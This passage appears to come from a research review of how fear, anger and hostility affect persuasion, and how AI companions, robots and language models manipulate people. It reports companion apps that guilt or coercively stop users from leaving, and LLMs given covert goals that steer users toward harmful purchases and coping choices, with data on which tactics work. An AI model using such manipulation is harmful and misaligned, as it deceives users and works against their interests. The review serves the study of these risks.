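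*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) reports that fear appeals had an average effect of d = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions or behaviour, across 248 samples with 27,372 participants. At that size, a typical person who has seen a fear appeal scores higher on these measures than about 61% of people who have not. Statements about efficacy increased the effect, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired. The appeals also worked better for one-time actions than for repeated ones.

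A phishing email meets these conditions fairly well, since it offers a link that supposedly removes the danger and takes only one click. A chatbot could do the same by warning of a threat to someone's savings and offering to move the money. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that frightened people without suggesting anything they could do would be more likely to drive them away or make them stop listening.

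Fear-appeal studies measure whether people accept a message, and most of the messages are true. A smoker who quits after a frightening advertisement has not necessarily skipped any check. As for scrutiny itself, frightened people seem more motivated than angry people to examine a message but less able to control their thoughts. Fear could therefore make people check more often (raising c) but less well (lowering d).

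### Facing an angry speaker

People who read hostile output encounter expressed anger, but they do not always become angry themselves. *Angry expressions induce extensive processing of persuasive appeals* (Calanchini, Moons and Mackie, 2016) reports five experiments on this situation. Participants read a strong or weak argument on a matter such as university exams or road taxes, next to a photograph of its supposed author. The author's face expressed anger or another emotion, and in most of the experiments the text did too, with an opening such as "I'm angry that".

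In each of the first three experiments, strong arguments persuaded readers more than weak ones when the author looked angry. When the author looked frightened, sad, disgusted or happy, the quality of the argument made no reliable difference. The overall test for a difference between expressions was not significant in any single experiment, but it was significant when the three were combined (p = 0.02). The readers did not report feeling angrier, so the researchers concluded that an angry face signals a threat and that people examine a threatening person's argument more closely.

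The fifth experiment tested that explanation by changing where an angry man was looking. When he looked straight at the reader, 9 of 22 students who had read the strong argument said they would sign a petition for it, compared with 3 of 28 who had read the weak one. When he looked to the side, the figures were 6 of 28 and 6 of 26. The researchers had left out 56 people who misread the man's expression. With them included, the petition result held, but the results for the students' attitudes weakened. *Syllogisms delivered in an angry voice lead to improved performance* tested the same idea with speech and found that people solved logic problems better after hearing them in an angry voice than in a neutral one.

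These results suggest that hostile output could increase scrutiny. But Calanchini and colleagues report a complication in a footnote to the fourth experiment, whose analysis covers 181 American adults. Among people who don't usually enjoy thinking hard, the quality of the argument mattered more when the writer looked angry. Among people who do enjoy it, strong arguments persuaded more than weak ones when the writer looked frightened, but not when he looked angry. The researchers knew of no theory that would explain this and called for further study. If this holds up, hostility makes careless readers more careful and careful readers less so, which would be a problem for anyone who relies on careful people to catch errors. But this is a single unexpected result, and none of the writers in these experiments was angry with the reader.

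### Reactance

Unlike an angry photograph, an insult or an order is aimed at the reader. The usual response is reactance, the urge to resist a threat to one's freedom. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to stop arguing and apologise. The user notices the attempt at control, gets annoyed and thinks of reasons why the chatbot is wrong. The user may then refuse even a request that would otherwise have seemed acceptable. *The Nature of Psychological Reactance Revisited* (Rains, 2013), a meta-analysis, found that the data fitted best when reactance was treated as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts about the message. Walter and colleagues give the example of an appeal to guilt that goes too far and accidentally angers people, who then reject the message. They excluded such accidental anger from their analysis, so their averages do not cover an audience that a message has insulted.

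Reactance is the best reason to doubt that hostile output helps a bad claim succeed. It lowers e, and it raises c because searching for counter-arguments is a form of checking. But this checking is biased towards rejection. The user would reject a false claim, but could also reject a true one and be worse off, for example by dismissing a correct but rudely worded warning about a mistake in their code.

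People may also give in to an angry person without being persuaded. *The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) analysed 185 effects from 67 papers with 15,462 participants. People facing someone else's anger made larger concessions, but they also found the situation less fair, behaved less helpfully and thought less of the angry person, including that person's competence. These effects varied with culture and each side's power. As in the Stanford result, behaviour moved in the direction the other side wanted but opinion did not. Walter and colleagues likewise found that anger had a small effect on behaviour (r = 0.15) and no detectable effect on attitudes or intentions. Most of the studies of behaviour were about negotiation, where people can end an unpleasant exchange by conceding something.

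Anger wins concessions mainly when it seems legitimate. Calanchini and colleagues cite evidence that angry negotiators get more, and that anger reduces compliance when it seems inappropriate, for example when the angry person is asking for help. In one experiment in *Fret not thyself*, expressing anger in a persuasive message did not significantly change how far readers agreed. Most people would probably find anger inappropriate in a software assistant, because nobody has wronged it, so anger may be less effective from a chatbot than from a human negotiator. A system that controls something the user needs is in a stronger position, because the user may concede just to get on with the task.

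### Anger at somebody else

If the user is angry at a third party, reactance no longer protects them from the speaker. Campaigners rely on this when they tell smokers that tobacco companies have manipulated them. The smokers resent the companies, and the campaign offers them a way to act on that resentment. Walter and colleagues distinguish this kind of anger, which comes from the subject of the message, from ambient anger, which people already feel about something unrelated. The table shows how anger affected people's attitudes under different conditions. A positive number means that anger moved them towards the message.

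| Condition | Effect of anger on attitudes (r) |
|---|---|
| The message's own subject arouses the anger | 0.03 |
| The anger comes from something unrelated | −0.09 |
| The message has strong arguments | 0.09 |
| The message has weak arguments | −0.05 |
| The message says that a recommended action would work | 0.07 |
| The message gives no such assurance | −0.08 |

All of these effects are small. Even a correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in people's attitudes, and the figure of 0.03 could easily be zero. Anger at a third party is therefore not a reliable way to persuade people. It seems mainly to avoid the negative effect of unrelated anger, and to work somewhat better when the message has good arguments or offers an effective way to act. That negative effect also seems to conflict with the Stanford experiment, in which a rigged game made people more willing to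 buy from advertisers who had nothing to do with the game. Both results could hold if anger makes people more eager to act without improving their opinion of the message, but no study has tested this directly.

The source of the anger also matters for how carefully people read. *A Cognitive-Emotional Model to Explain Message Framing Effects* tested four versions of a message about eating less meat. Participants who were angrier at the message relied more on mental shortcuts in three of the versions and had a lower opinion of the message in all four. Those who were more frightened by it had a higher opinion of it. These are correlations, and people who disliked the message from the start may have become both angry and inattentive.

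Most research on anger at third parties comes from political psychology. According to *From outrage to action*, a review of this research, angry people believe that an identifiable actor is blocking their goals and that they can do something about it. Angry citizens pay more attention to politics and take part more, but they are also more partisan, more punitive and less open to other views. An angry person may scrutinise an opponent closely but an ally hardly at all. A chatbot that turned a user against an employer could benefit from this, because the user would be checking the employer's statements rather than the chatbot's.

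### False news and outrage

Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on Emotion Promotes Belief in Fake News*, found that people who reported stronger emotions at the start of a study believed more false headlines, but not more true ones. This held for a wide range of emotions. In further experiments with 3,884 participants in total, people asked to rely on emotion believed false headlines more than people asked to rely on reason. These experiments told people to trust their feelings rather than making them angry, so the result has more to do with how people use an emotion than with whether they have one.

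*Anger increases susceptibility to misinformation* (Greenstein and Franklin, 2020) tested the effect of anger on memory in 79 adults, according to a summary by the health website FoundMyFitness. Participants watched part of a film, sat through an interview that was either neutral or designed to anger them, and then answered questions that contained false details. Anger made them more susceptible to the false details. This shows an effect on how well people resist false details about something they saw themselves, which is a different task from judging a stranger's claim.

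Outrage is anger at a perceived wrong, and on social media the wrongdoer is usually a third party. *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* (Brady and colleagues, 2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about divisive political issues and found that each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (Burton, Cruz and Hahn, 2021) showed that such correlations can be fragile. The model based on moral and emotional words did no better than a deliberately absurd one that counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet.

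*Misinformation Exploits Outrage to Spread Online* (McLoughlin et al., 2024) has stronger evidence, from more than a million Facebook links, 44,529 tweets and two experiments. Unreliable sources provoked more outrage than trustworthy ones, and outrage increased the sharing of misinformation at least as much as the sharing of real news. People were also inclined to share outrageous misinformation without reading it first. This is a fall in c in the formula, and some of the most direct evidence that anger at a third party goes with less checking. But people can share a link without losing anything or believing it, and they may take more care before they send money or approve a request.

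## Experiments with hostile and coercive machines

The experiments on anger described so far used rigged games, photographs and messages from people. Other researchers have tested how people respond to machines that act clingy, insult them or express anger at them. Between them, these studies measured whether people stayed in a conversation, made worse decisions or made concessions.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

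Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they profit when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye. They found farewells in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app, with higher rates in longer conversations. An app can therefore often tell when a user is about to leave.

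The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The team ran this exchange 200 times per app, and two team members classified the replies. Across the five commercial apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. De Freitas said in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that the overall rate was "much, much larger" than the team had expected.

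Most of the manipulative replies were needy rather than hostile. In about a third, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon, and in a fifth it suggested that leaving would hurt it. Coercive restraint, in which the companion writes as if the user needs its permission to go, appeared in 13% of the manipulative replies, or about 5% of all replies from the commercial apps. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some creators may have written their characters to be possessive. The audit therefore shows how often users are likely to meet such replies, but not whether the companies intended them.

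#### What the replies did

To test whether the replies prolong conversations, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a prewritten farewell and received one of six scripted replies. A button for ending the conversation then appeared, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The table shows how much participants chatted, on average, after Jessie's reply.

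| Type of reply | Sample wording | Seconds | Messages | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (control) | "Goodbye and take care." | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Guilt about need | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Coercive restraint | "No, you're not going." | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
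| Teasing hook | "I want to say one more thing." | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one, and the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≤ 0.001 for each comparison). People stayed four times as long after coercive restraint and six times as long after the teasing hook. The standard deviation after the coercive reply was 125 seconds, twice the average, which suggests that a few people stayed for a long time while many left quickly.

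The researchers also asked participants how angry, curious and guilty they had felt right after Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. They used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular feeling. If a reply raises anger by *a* points, and each extra point goes with *b* more words among people who received the same reply, the analysis attributes *a* × *b* of the extra words to anger.

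Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after every manipulative reply, but none of the extra time. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that annoyed people, reacting against a threat to their freedom, sent short corrections and then left. Curiosity explained part of the teasing hook's effect on all three measures. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects.

These explanations are less certain than the figures in the table. The researchers assigned the replies at random but could not do the same with participants' feelings, which they asked about only after the chat. Someone who had just argued with Jessie might have remembered being angrier because of the argument.

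The team also read 250 of the chats that continued, 50 for each type of manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them, people said again that they wanted to leave. In 42.8% they answered politely, and in 14.8% they objected or showed discomfort. Coercive restraint drew the most objections, at 32.6%, including "Are you threatening me?" People still answered politely in 43.5% of the coercive restraint chats, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening. After the teasing hook, everyone who continued showed curiosity.

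Much of the extra engagement consisted of people trying to leave without being rude. Every reply except the neutral goodbye also invited a response, so a friendly question would have been a useful comparison. It might have kept people almost as long as a coercive order.

In the formula S = e(1 − cd), this experiment measured only part of e, because it recorded whether people stayed in the conversation but not whether they would have complied. Someone who types "You can't stop me" has stayed but is hardly more willing to comply. The experiment also did not measure c or d, because Jessie's scripted replies gave people nothing to check.

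#### Conversation length and cost to the company

A longer conversation might make people more attached and so easier to keep talking. De Freitas and colleagues tested this with 1,160 Americans who chatted with Jessie for either 5 or 15 minutes before the farewell. The teasing hook worked equally well after both. The hook made people more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. The researchers did not test the other tactics here, so the effect of guilt or threats could still depend on attachment. Ten more minutes is also a small difference compared with months of daily use.

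In the last experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app, read one of the farewell exchanges and rated their reactions from 0 to 100. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 45.6 after the neutral reply, 73.8 after coercive restraint and 70.0 after the needy reply. Their intention to criticise the app to others averaged 35.5 after the neutral reply and 67.3 after coercive restraint, which also made them more inclined to say that the company deserved to be sued. The teasing hook had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes compared with the neutral reply, although people rated it as more manipulative.

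These were reactions to an imaginary app, so they may overstate how many people would actually quit. If they are roughly right, coercion raises e for a minute and lowers it over the following weeks. A company that tracked only session length would see just the gain, but if it also tracked how many people quit, it would have good reason to drop coercion and keep the hook.

Noticing manipulation does not always protect people from it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which proposes tools to defend users, cites evidence that people who recognise a manipulative design still report that it influences them. The polite replies to Jessie are consistent with this evidence.

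Long-term users interviewed by Chen and Hiniker (2026) for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described harsher behaviour than anything in these experiments. The 16 participants had dated an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, and most shared excerpts from their chats. One woman's companion, which another user had modelled on a mentally ill character from a book, told her she looked like an idiot. When she wanted to break up, it threatened suicide, and she became afraid to try another AI relationship. A second woman, whose companion was jealous of her boyfriend, started calling him "my boy best friend" because the companion took that a little better. A third said arguments used up her free messages and she then had to pay for more, so quarrels may earn a company money in the short run. Some of the 16 had posted publicly about their companions, so their experiences may be unusually intense.

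### A robot that disparages its opponent

Whether someone stays in a chat is a poor measure of how well they are thinking. Roth, Reig and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured the quality of people's decisions directly in *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*. They had 40 people play 35 rounds of a game against Pepper, a humanoid robot made by SoftBank Robotics. Regardless of how well people played, the robot made encouraging comments to some, such as "you are a great player", and discouraging comments to others, such as "you are a terrible player".

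In each round, the player chose one of eight gates to attack. The screen showed the reward for an unguarded gate (R), the penalty for a guarded one (Y) and the probability of a guard (g). The expected value of a gate is

U = R(1 − g) − Yg

A gate with a reward of 8, a penalty of 4 and a one-in-four chance of a guard is therefore worth 8 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = 5 points on average. A perfectly rational player would always pick the gate with the highest value. To measure how close people came to this, Roth and colleagues used a standard model in which the probability of choosing gate *i* is

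P(i) = exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ)

The number λ measures how rational the player is. When λ is zero, the player picks a gate at random, and as λ grows, the player picks the best gate more reliably.

The estimate of λ was 0.58 for encouraged players and 0.51 for disparaged ones. If one gate was worth a point more than another, encouraged players were therefore 1.79 times as likely to choose it, and disparaged players 1.66 times. Roth and colleagues conclude that discouraging comments caused less rational play. But they report no significance test for the difference in λ, and disparaged players won slightly more often (16 of 20, against 15 of 20), though that gap could easily be chance.

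Some participants played a second session in which the robot switched its manner, and their results are another reason for doubt. Those who began with the disparaging robot scored 0.39, then 0.49 with the encouraging one. Those who began with the encouraging robot scored 0.23, then 0.30 with the disparaging one. Both groups improved with practice, and the group that started with the disparaging robot scored higher in both sessions. The differences between the players in this subgroup were thus larger than the effect the study attributes to the robot's comments.

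The study also had no silent robot for comparison, so disparagement may have hurt people's play, encouragement may have helped it, or both may have been distracting. Twelve participants thought the robot was trying to distract them, including four who had heard only encouragement. In an earlier study, people who played the same game online without a robot reached a λ of 0.77, but they were paid according to their results, and Pepper's opponents were not.

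One player said that the discouraging robot "kept making me doubt myself". Someone who felt the same doubt while checking a chatbot's answer might find a fault and then decide they had misunderstood, which would lower d. Pepper's opponents had all the relevant numbers in front of them and no claim to verify, so the game can show only whether insults disturb reasoning. The evidence on that conflicts, since Roth and colleagues cite an experiment in which a threatening robot improved people's control of their attention.

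### Negotiating with an angry machine

The research on anger between people found that they often concede more to an angry negotiator. A common explanation is that they take the anger as a sign of the negotiator's limits. If a buyer gets angry at an offer, the seller infers that the buyer's limit is near and gives way to save the deal. Whether a machine's anger has the same effect depends on whether people think it means anything.

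*The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents* (de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2011) describes an experiment in which students negotiated with what they knew was a computer. Each student sold a batch of phones, bargaining over price, warranty and service contract, and could earn up to 760 points, or nothing if they reached no agreement. The program made the same sequence of offers to everyone. After the first, third and fifth rounds, it showed anger, happiness or no emotion, either on an animated face or in text such as "This is a ridiculous offer, it really pisses me off".

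Students' demands fell between the first and sixth rounds by an average of 151 points with the angry program, 100 with the neutral one and 48 with the happy one. The difference between the angry and happy programs was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the difference between the angry and neutral ones was not (p = 0.159). The analysis covers 126 students. The researchers excluded another 24 who had settled before the sixth round because they thought these students were probably not taking the task seriously, but this could have removed some of the people who gave in fastest.

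Two years later, de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, in *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*, varied what people believed about their opponent. They noted that the earlier programs had human names such as Ethan, which might have blurred the difference between person and machine. They told some participants that a computer program controlled the face on the screen and others that another participant did, but everyone faced the same program. The table shows the average concessions of the 72 people in the analysis.

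| What participants believed | Angry face | Neutral face |
|---|---|---|
| A computer program controlled the face | 167 points | 157 points |
| Another participant controlled the face | 287 points | 102 points |

Anger had almost no effect when people thought they were facing a computer (r = 0.034) but a large effect when they thought they were facing a person (r = 0.502). The researchers tested the two effects separately and did not test the difference between them. A rough calculation from their published figures, assuming equal group sizes, suggests that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02), but its size is very uncertain because there were so few participants.

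This result contradicts the theory that people automatically treat computers like people. It fits a rival theory, in which a machine influences people more when they think it has a mind. The result may not hold in the future. De Melo and colleagues attribute it to people's "current suspicion" about machine minds, and their program had a face and a script but could not hold a conversation. Some users of companion apps already talk about a chatbot's feelings as real, and they may respond to its anger much as they would to a person's. A system that passed itself off as human could have the same influence even if attitudes toward machines did not change.

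The program's angry messages were in effect a bluff, since it had no bargaining limit and would have made the same offers whatever the participant did. Participants could not check this because they could not see its payoffs. Their concessions show a rise in willingness to comply, which belongs to e, when cd was close to zero. The experiments cannot show whether people would have conceded as much if they could have looked up the program's limit.

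The target of the anger also matters. In a study of human negotiation that de Melo and colleagues cite, negotiators won concessions when they directed anger at the offer but not when they directed it at the person. Their own program expressed anger straight after each offer so that people would connect the anger with the offer. Bing Chat directed its anger at a person when it called its user "unreasonable and stubborn", so this research gives little reason to think the insult would have made the user give way.

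### Rude and angry language models

More recent experiments have used language models. The closest one with human participants tested bluntness, which is milder than hostility. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 Americans imagined telling a chatbot about a plan that went against advice they had accepted, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure. GPT-4o then tried to change their minds. The blunt version told them what not to do and what to do instead, while the polite version offered a suggestion. A third version expressed disapproval as if by accident and then corrected itself.

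On scales from 1 to 7, the blunt version caused more anger than the polite one (2.45 against 1.73) and a stronger sense that the chatbot threatened people's freedom (2.75 against 2.00). People also found it less persuasive (2.62 against 3.44). But they rated the versions similarly for making them stop and think and for grabbing their attention. If those ratings reflect how carefully people considered the advice, bluntness lowered e and left scrutiny about the same. The ratings are weak evidence of scrutiny, because people can misjudge how hard they have thought and because the advice was sound.

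Rudeness does not always reduce compliance. Cox and colleagues cite a study of robots that encouraged physical exercise, in which impolite robots made people feel more competitive and work harder. The participants had presumably agreed to exercise, so the rudeness may have pushed them towards a goal they already had. A user who doubts a chatbot's claim does not start with the goal of accepting it.

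*Deal Me Maybe* (2026) had language models negotiate with each other. Models playing angry buyers drew larger concessions from sellers but rarely reached a deal, while happy buyers closed the most deals but won the smallest concessions. These results can't stand in for evidence about people, but they illustrate the trade-off in the formula, in which anger can win more from those who keep negotiating and still lose overall because too many talks collapse.

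### Staying, deciding worse and conceding

Hostility seems to affect the three outcomes in different ways. Keeping someone in a chat for another minute is easy, because many people will answer one more message out of politeness or annoyance. To worsen decisions, the remarks need only distract people or shake their confidence, which could happen even to someone who doesn't believe the machine has feelings. One of Pepper's opponents disliked its comments but said "I can't blame it" because of its programming. Winning a concession is harder, because the person has to believe that the anger reveals a real limit.

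Participants also differed in what they stood to lose by leaving. Jessie's users could leave by clicking a button and lose nothing, and most of those who kept typing repeated that they were going. The students selling phones would have earned no points without a deal, so they had a reason to put up with an angry opponent. Dealing with a chatbot that controls a refund or access to an account is more like that negotiation than like using a companion app.

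The evidence is strongest that hostile and coercive machines make people stay, weaker that they make people concede, and weakest that they make people decide worse. The evidence on staying comes from large samples, and the effect appeared for every tactic. In both experiments on conceding, anger from a counterpart identified as a computer had a small and non-significant effect compared with no emotion.

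None of these experiments measured whether people checked a claim. To measure c and d, researchers could have a chatbot give wrong answers, politely to some users and with insults to others, and provide a page where any user could look up the correct answer. The share of users who opened the page would measure c, and the share of those who then rejected the wrong answer would measure d. Researchers would also have to count the users who left, since an insulted user who closes the window has not accepted the answer.

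## Experiments on emotional cues in AI persuasion

The experiments with companion apps and robots mostly tested scripted lines. Other researchers have let a language model argue freely with people, counted the emotional cues in its replies and measured what people believed or did afterwards. Their results give some idea of how much fear, guilt, blame and urgency add to persuasion when the model can also give reasons.

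### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published nine experiments with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). All nine experiments used Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, for example, they divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. Under explicit steering, the model had a covert goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues. In another condition, the model had a covert goal but no instruction to use the cues, and the researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. People in the control condition turned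 over static cards that favoured one side instead of talking to an AI. Conversations with the model lasted at least five exchanges.

Participants then gave their opinion again and made two choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to speak to a financial adviser and risk an extra bonus of about a dollar on the funds they had chosen. In the health experiments, they could ask to speak to a health adviser and give up bonus money for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements.

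The table gives the share of people who showed each outcome, calculated from the published counts. "Strengthened view" covers people who started neutral or on the side the model or cards favoured, and moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. "Changed sides" covers people who started opposed and crossed the midpoint.

| Subject | Outcome | Explicit steering | Covert goal alone | Static cards |
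|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthened view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Public policy | Changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Public policy | Signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Public policy | Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | Strengthened view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance | Changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance | Invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
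| Health | Strengthened view | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health | Changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health | Asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. Under explicit steering, 316 people strengthened their view about the funds and 328 did not. With the cards, 99 did and 489 did not. The odds ratio is (316/328) / (99/489), or about 4.8, the largest in the study.

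The model had much less influence on people's views about health. With a covert goal alone, it was worse than the cards at strengthening those views. Participants found the health model repetitive and not very knowledgeable, which the researchers suggest may be due to its safety guardrails. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group.

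Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to commit to action on health and public policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. As in the Stanford experiment with misleading advertisements, changes in behaviour did not match changes in belief.

Comparing the model with the cards is a poor test of emotional cues, because a chatbot can also answer questions and respond to objections. Comparing explicit steering with a covert goal alone is more useful, since both groups talked to the same model.

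### More cues, similar outcomes

A language model judge checked the replies in the public policy experiments for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other groups, sowing doubt about the person's environment, sowing doubt about the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The judge was accurate on clear examples but much less accurate on borderline ones, so the rates are approximate.

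Cues appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% with a covert goal alone. If cues occurred independently in each reply, about 84% of five-reply conversations under explicit steering would have contained at least one, compared with 37% with a covert goal alone. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

The 8.8% rate with real people matters because nobody had asked for these cues. The researchers also ran conversations in which a language model played the participant. In these simulations, cues appeared in 22.3% of replies when the persuading model had a covert goal, but in only 1.9% when its task was to help the simulated person decide. Giving a model something to argue for seems to be enough to produce some manipulation. The 22.3% is well above 8.8%, so simulations may exaggerate how often users would see such cues.

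Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues but did not significantly change any of the four public policy outcomes. Across all three subjects, it significantly changed three of the twelve outcomes. More people strengthened their views about the funds and about the supplements, and more people changed sides about the supplements. None of the six differences in behaviour was significant.

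Even the three significant differences may not come from emotional cues. The researchers did not count cues in the finance and health conversations. They also mention the order not to deceive only for the model given just a covert goal. If the explicitly steered model had no such order, it may have done better in health by making bolder claims about the supplements.

The cues may have had an effect even though the difference was not significant. In the public policy experiments, 49% of initially opposed people changed sides under explicit steering and 46% did so with a covert goal alone. A rough calculation from the counts puts the ratio of the odds between about 0.9 and 1.5, so the cues could have slightly reduced the number of people who changed sides or meaningfully increased it. The data rule out a very large effect, such as doubling the odds.

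People's opinions of the chatbot barely changed either. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who discussed public policy rated its helpfulness at 4.24 under explicit steering and 4.25 with a covert goal alone. They rated it slightly less balanced under explicit steering (3.50 versus 3.70). The model seems to have used its cues smoothly enough to avoid open quarrels like Bing Chat's, so the experiments provide little evidence about output that obviously annoys people.

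### Which cues went with a change of belief

Some cues might persuade people while others put them off, and the total number of cues could hide these opposite effects. Akbulut and colleagues therefore examined whether the presence of each cue was correlated with the outcomes. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where the model maligned other groups or sowed doubt about the person's environment. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour.

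Whom the AI blames may explain part of this pattern. In an appeal to guilt, the AI says that the user has done wrong, or will do wrong by failing to act, which makes this the closest of the eight cues to hostile output. Maligning directs the blame at somebody else, so the user has less reason to resist the AI, as with anger at a third party.

The result for fear is more surprising, because fear appeals have a small positive effect in public health. However, Akbulut and colleagues counted only appeals that exaggerated or invented a danger. Someone chatting about facial recognition or high-speed rail also has no easy way to remove the danger.

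There are several reasons not to treat the correlations as effects:

- The model chose when to use each cue. It may have turned to guilt or fear when a user was already resisting, in which case the resistance caused the cue.
- Some topics invite certain cues. A debate about tax breaks for private schools makes it easy to malign the wealthy, while one about police surveillance makes it easy to frighten people. If people are also easier to persuade on some topics, the cue and the outcome would be correlated even if the cue did nothing.
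- The researchers did not correct the correlations for multiple testing. Eight cues and four outcomes would make 32 tests, of which one or two would be expected to pass the 5% threshold by chance.

The study by Akbulut and colleagues provides no good evidence on whether false urgency, the cue closest to a scammer's deadline, works. Their analysis included only cues with more than 100 observations, and they do not state whether false urgency met that threshold. It is not among the four cues for which they describe an association, or among the three most frequent cues, which were fear, maligning and guilt.

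King (2026) wrote in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a post on DeepMind's website, that some tactics "may be more likely to result in harmful outcomes" but that this needs more research. This wording, though cautious, goes slightly beyond the correlations, which concern changes of belief. King also warned that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

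### Participants could not check

A more basic limitation of the study as evidence about scrutiny is that participants in the public policy experiments could not look up anything the model told them. The researchers prohibited them from leaving the browser window so that they would not discover that the campaign groups were invented.

In the formula S = e(1 − cd), c (checking) was therefore close to zero for any claim that people could not judge from what they already knew, so S was roughly equal to e (willingness to comply). The experiments show that extra cues had little effect on e, but they could not show whether an urgency cue stops people from checking such claims, because there was almost no checking to begin with.

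This matters most for sowing doubt about the environment, which Akbulut and colleagues define as questioning the information a person gets from other people or institutions such as the news media. Someone who distrusts the news may still look up a claim but dismiss what they find, which lowers d. Bing Chat did something similar when it cast doubt on the user's phone. In the DeepMind experiments, doubt could affect only what people already knew or believed, so its association with belief change may understate how well it would work on users who are free to check claims.

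### A covert aim with and without tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that assigned tactics more directly. In it, 233 people asked GPT-4o for advice about hypothetical situations. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Others decided how to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

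Each situation came with four options, one good and three harmful. Harmful purchases included products that probably did not exist, exceeded the budget, or had a low price but continuing fees. The harmful ways of coping were avoiding the problem, venting and self-blame. Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

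The chatbot came in three versions. The neutral one was designed to serve the user's interests. The second had a covert aim. It was instructed to promote a particular harmful option, and a scoring system gave it 100 points for that option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and scoring system, plus a list of established psychological tactics. All three had access to the results of the user's personality test.

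The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the good one. The percentages are shares of situations, and each person went through three.

| Chatbot | Purchases: switched to harmful | Purchases: switched to good | Emotional problems: switched to harmful | Emotional problems: switched to good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Covert aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
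| Covert aim with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The covert aim had a large effect, and adding the list of tactics made no measurable difference. The abstract gives slightly different purchase figures, 62.3% for the covert aim and 35.8% for the neutral chatbot, but the gap is large either way.

People's ratings were less uniform. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the covert aim raised ratings of the promoted purchase by 0.48 standard deviations without the tactics and 0.68 with them. For emotional problems, the increases were 0.56 without the tactics and 0.34 with them. The tactics may therefore have raised ratings slightly for purchases and lowered them slightly for emotional problems, but they did not change how often people switched. With only about 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points between the two manipulative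 chatbots.

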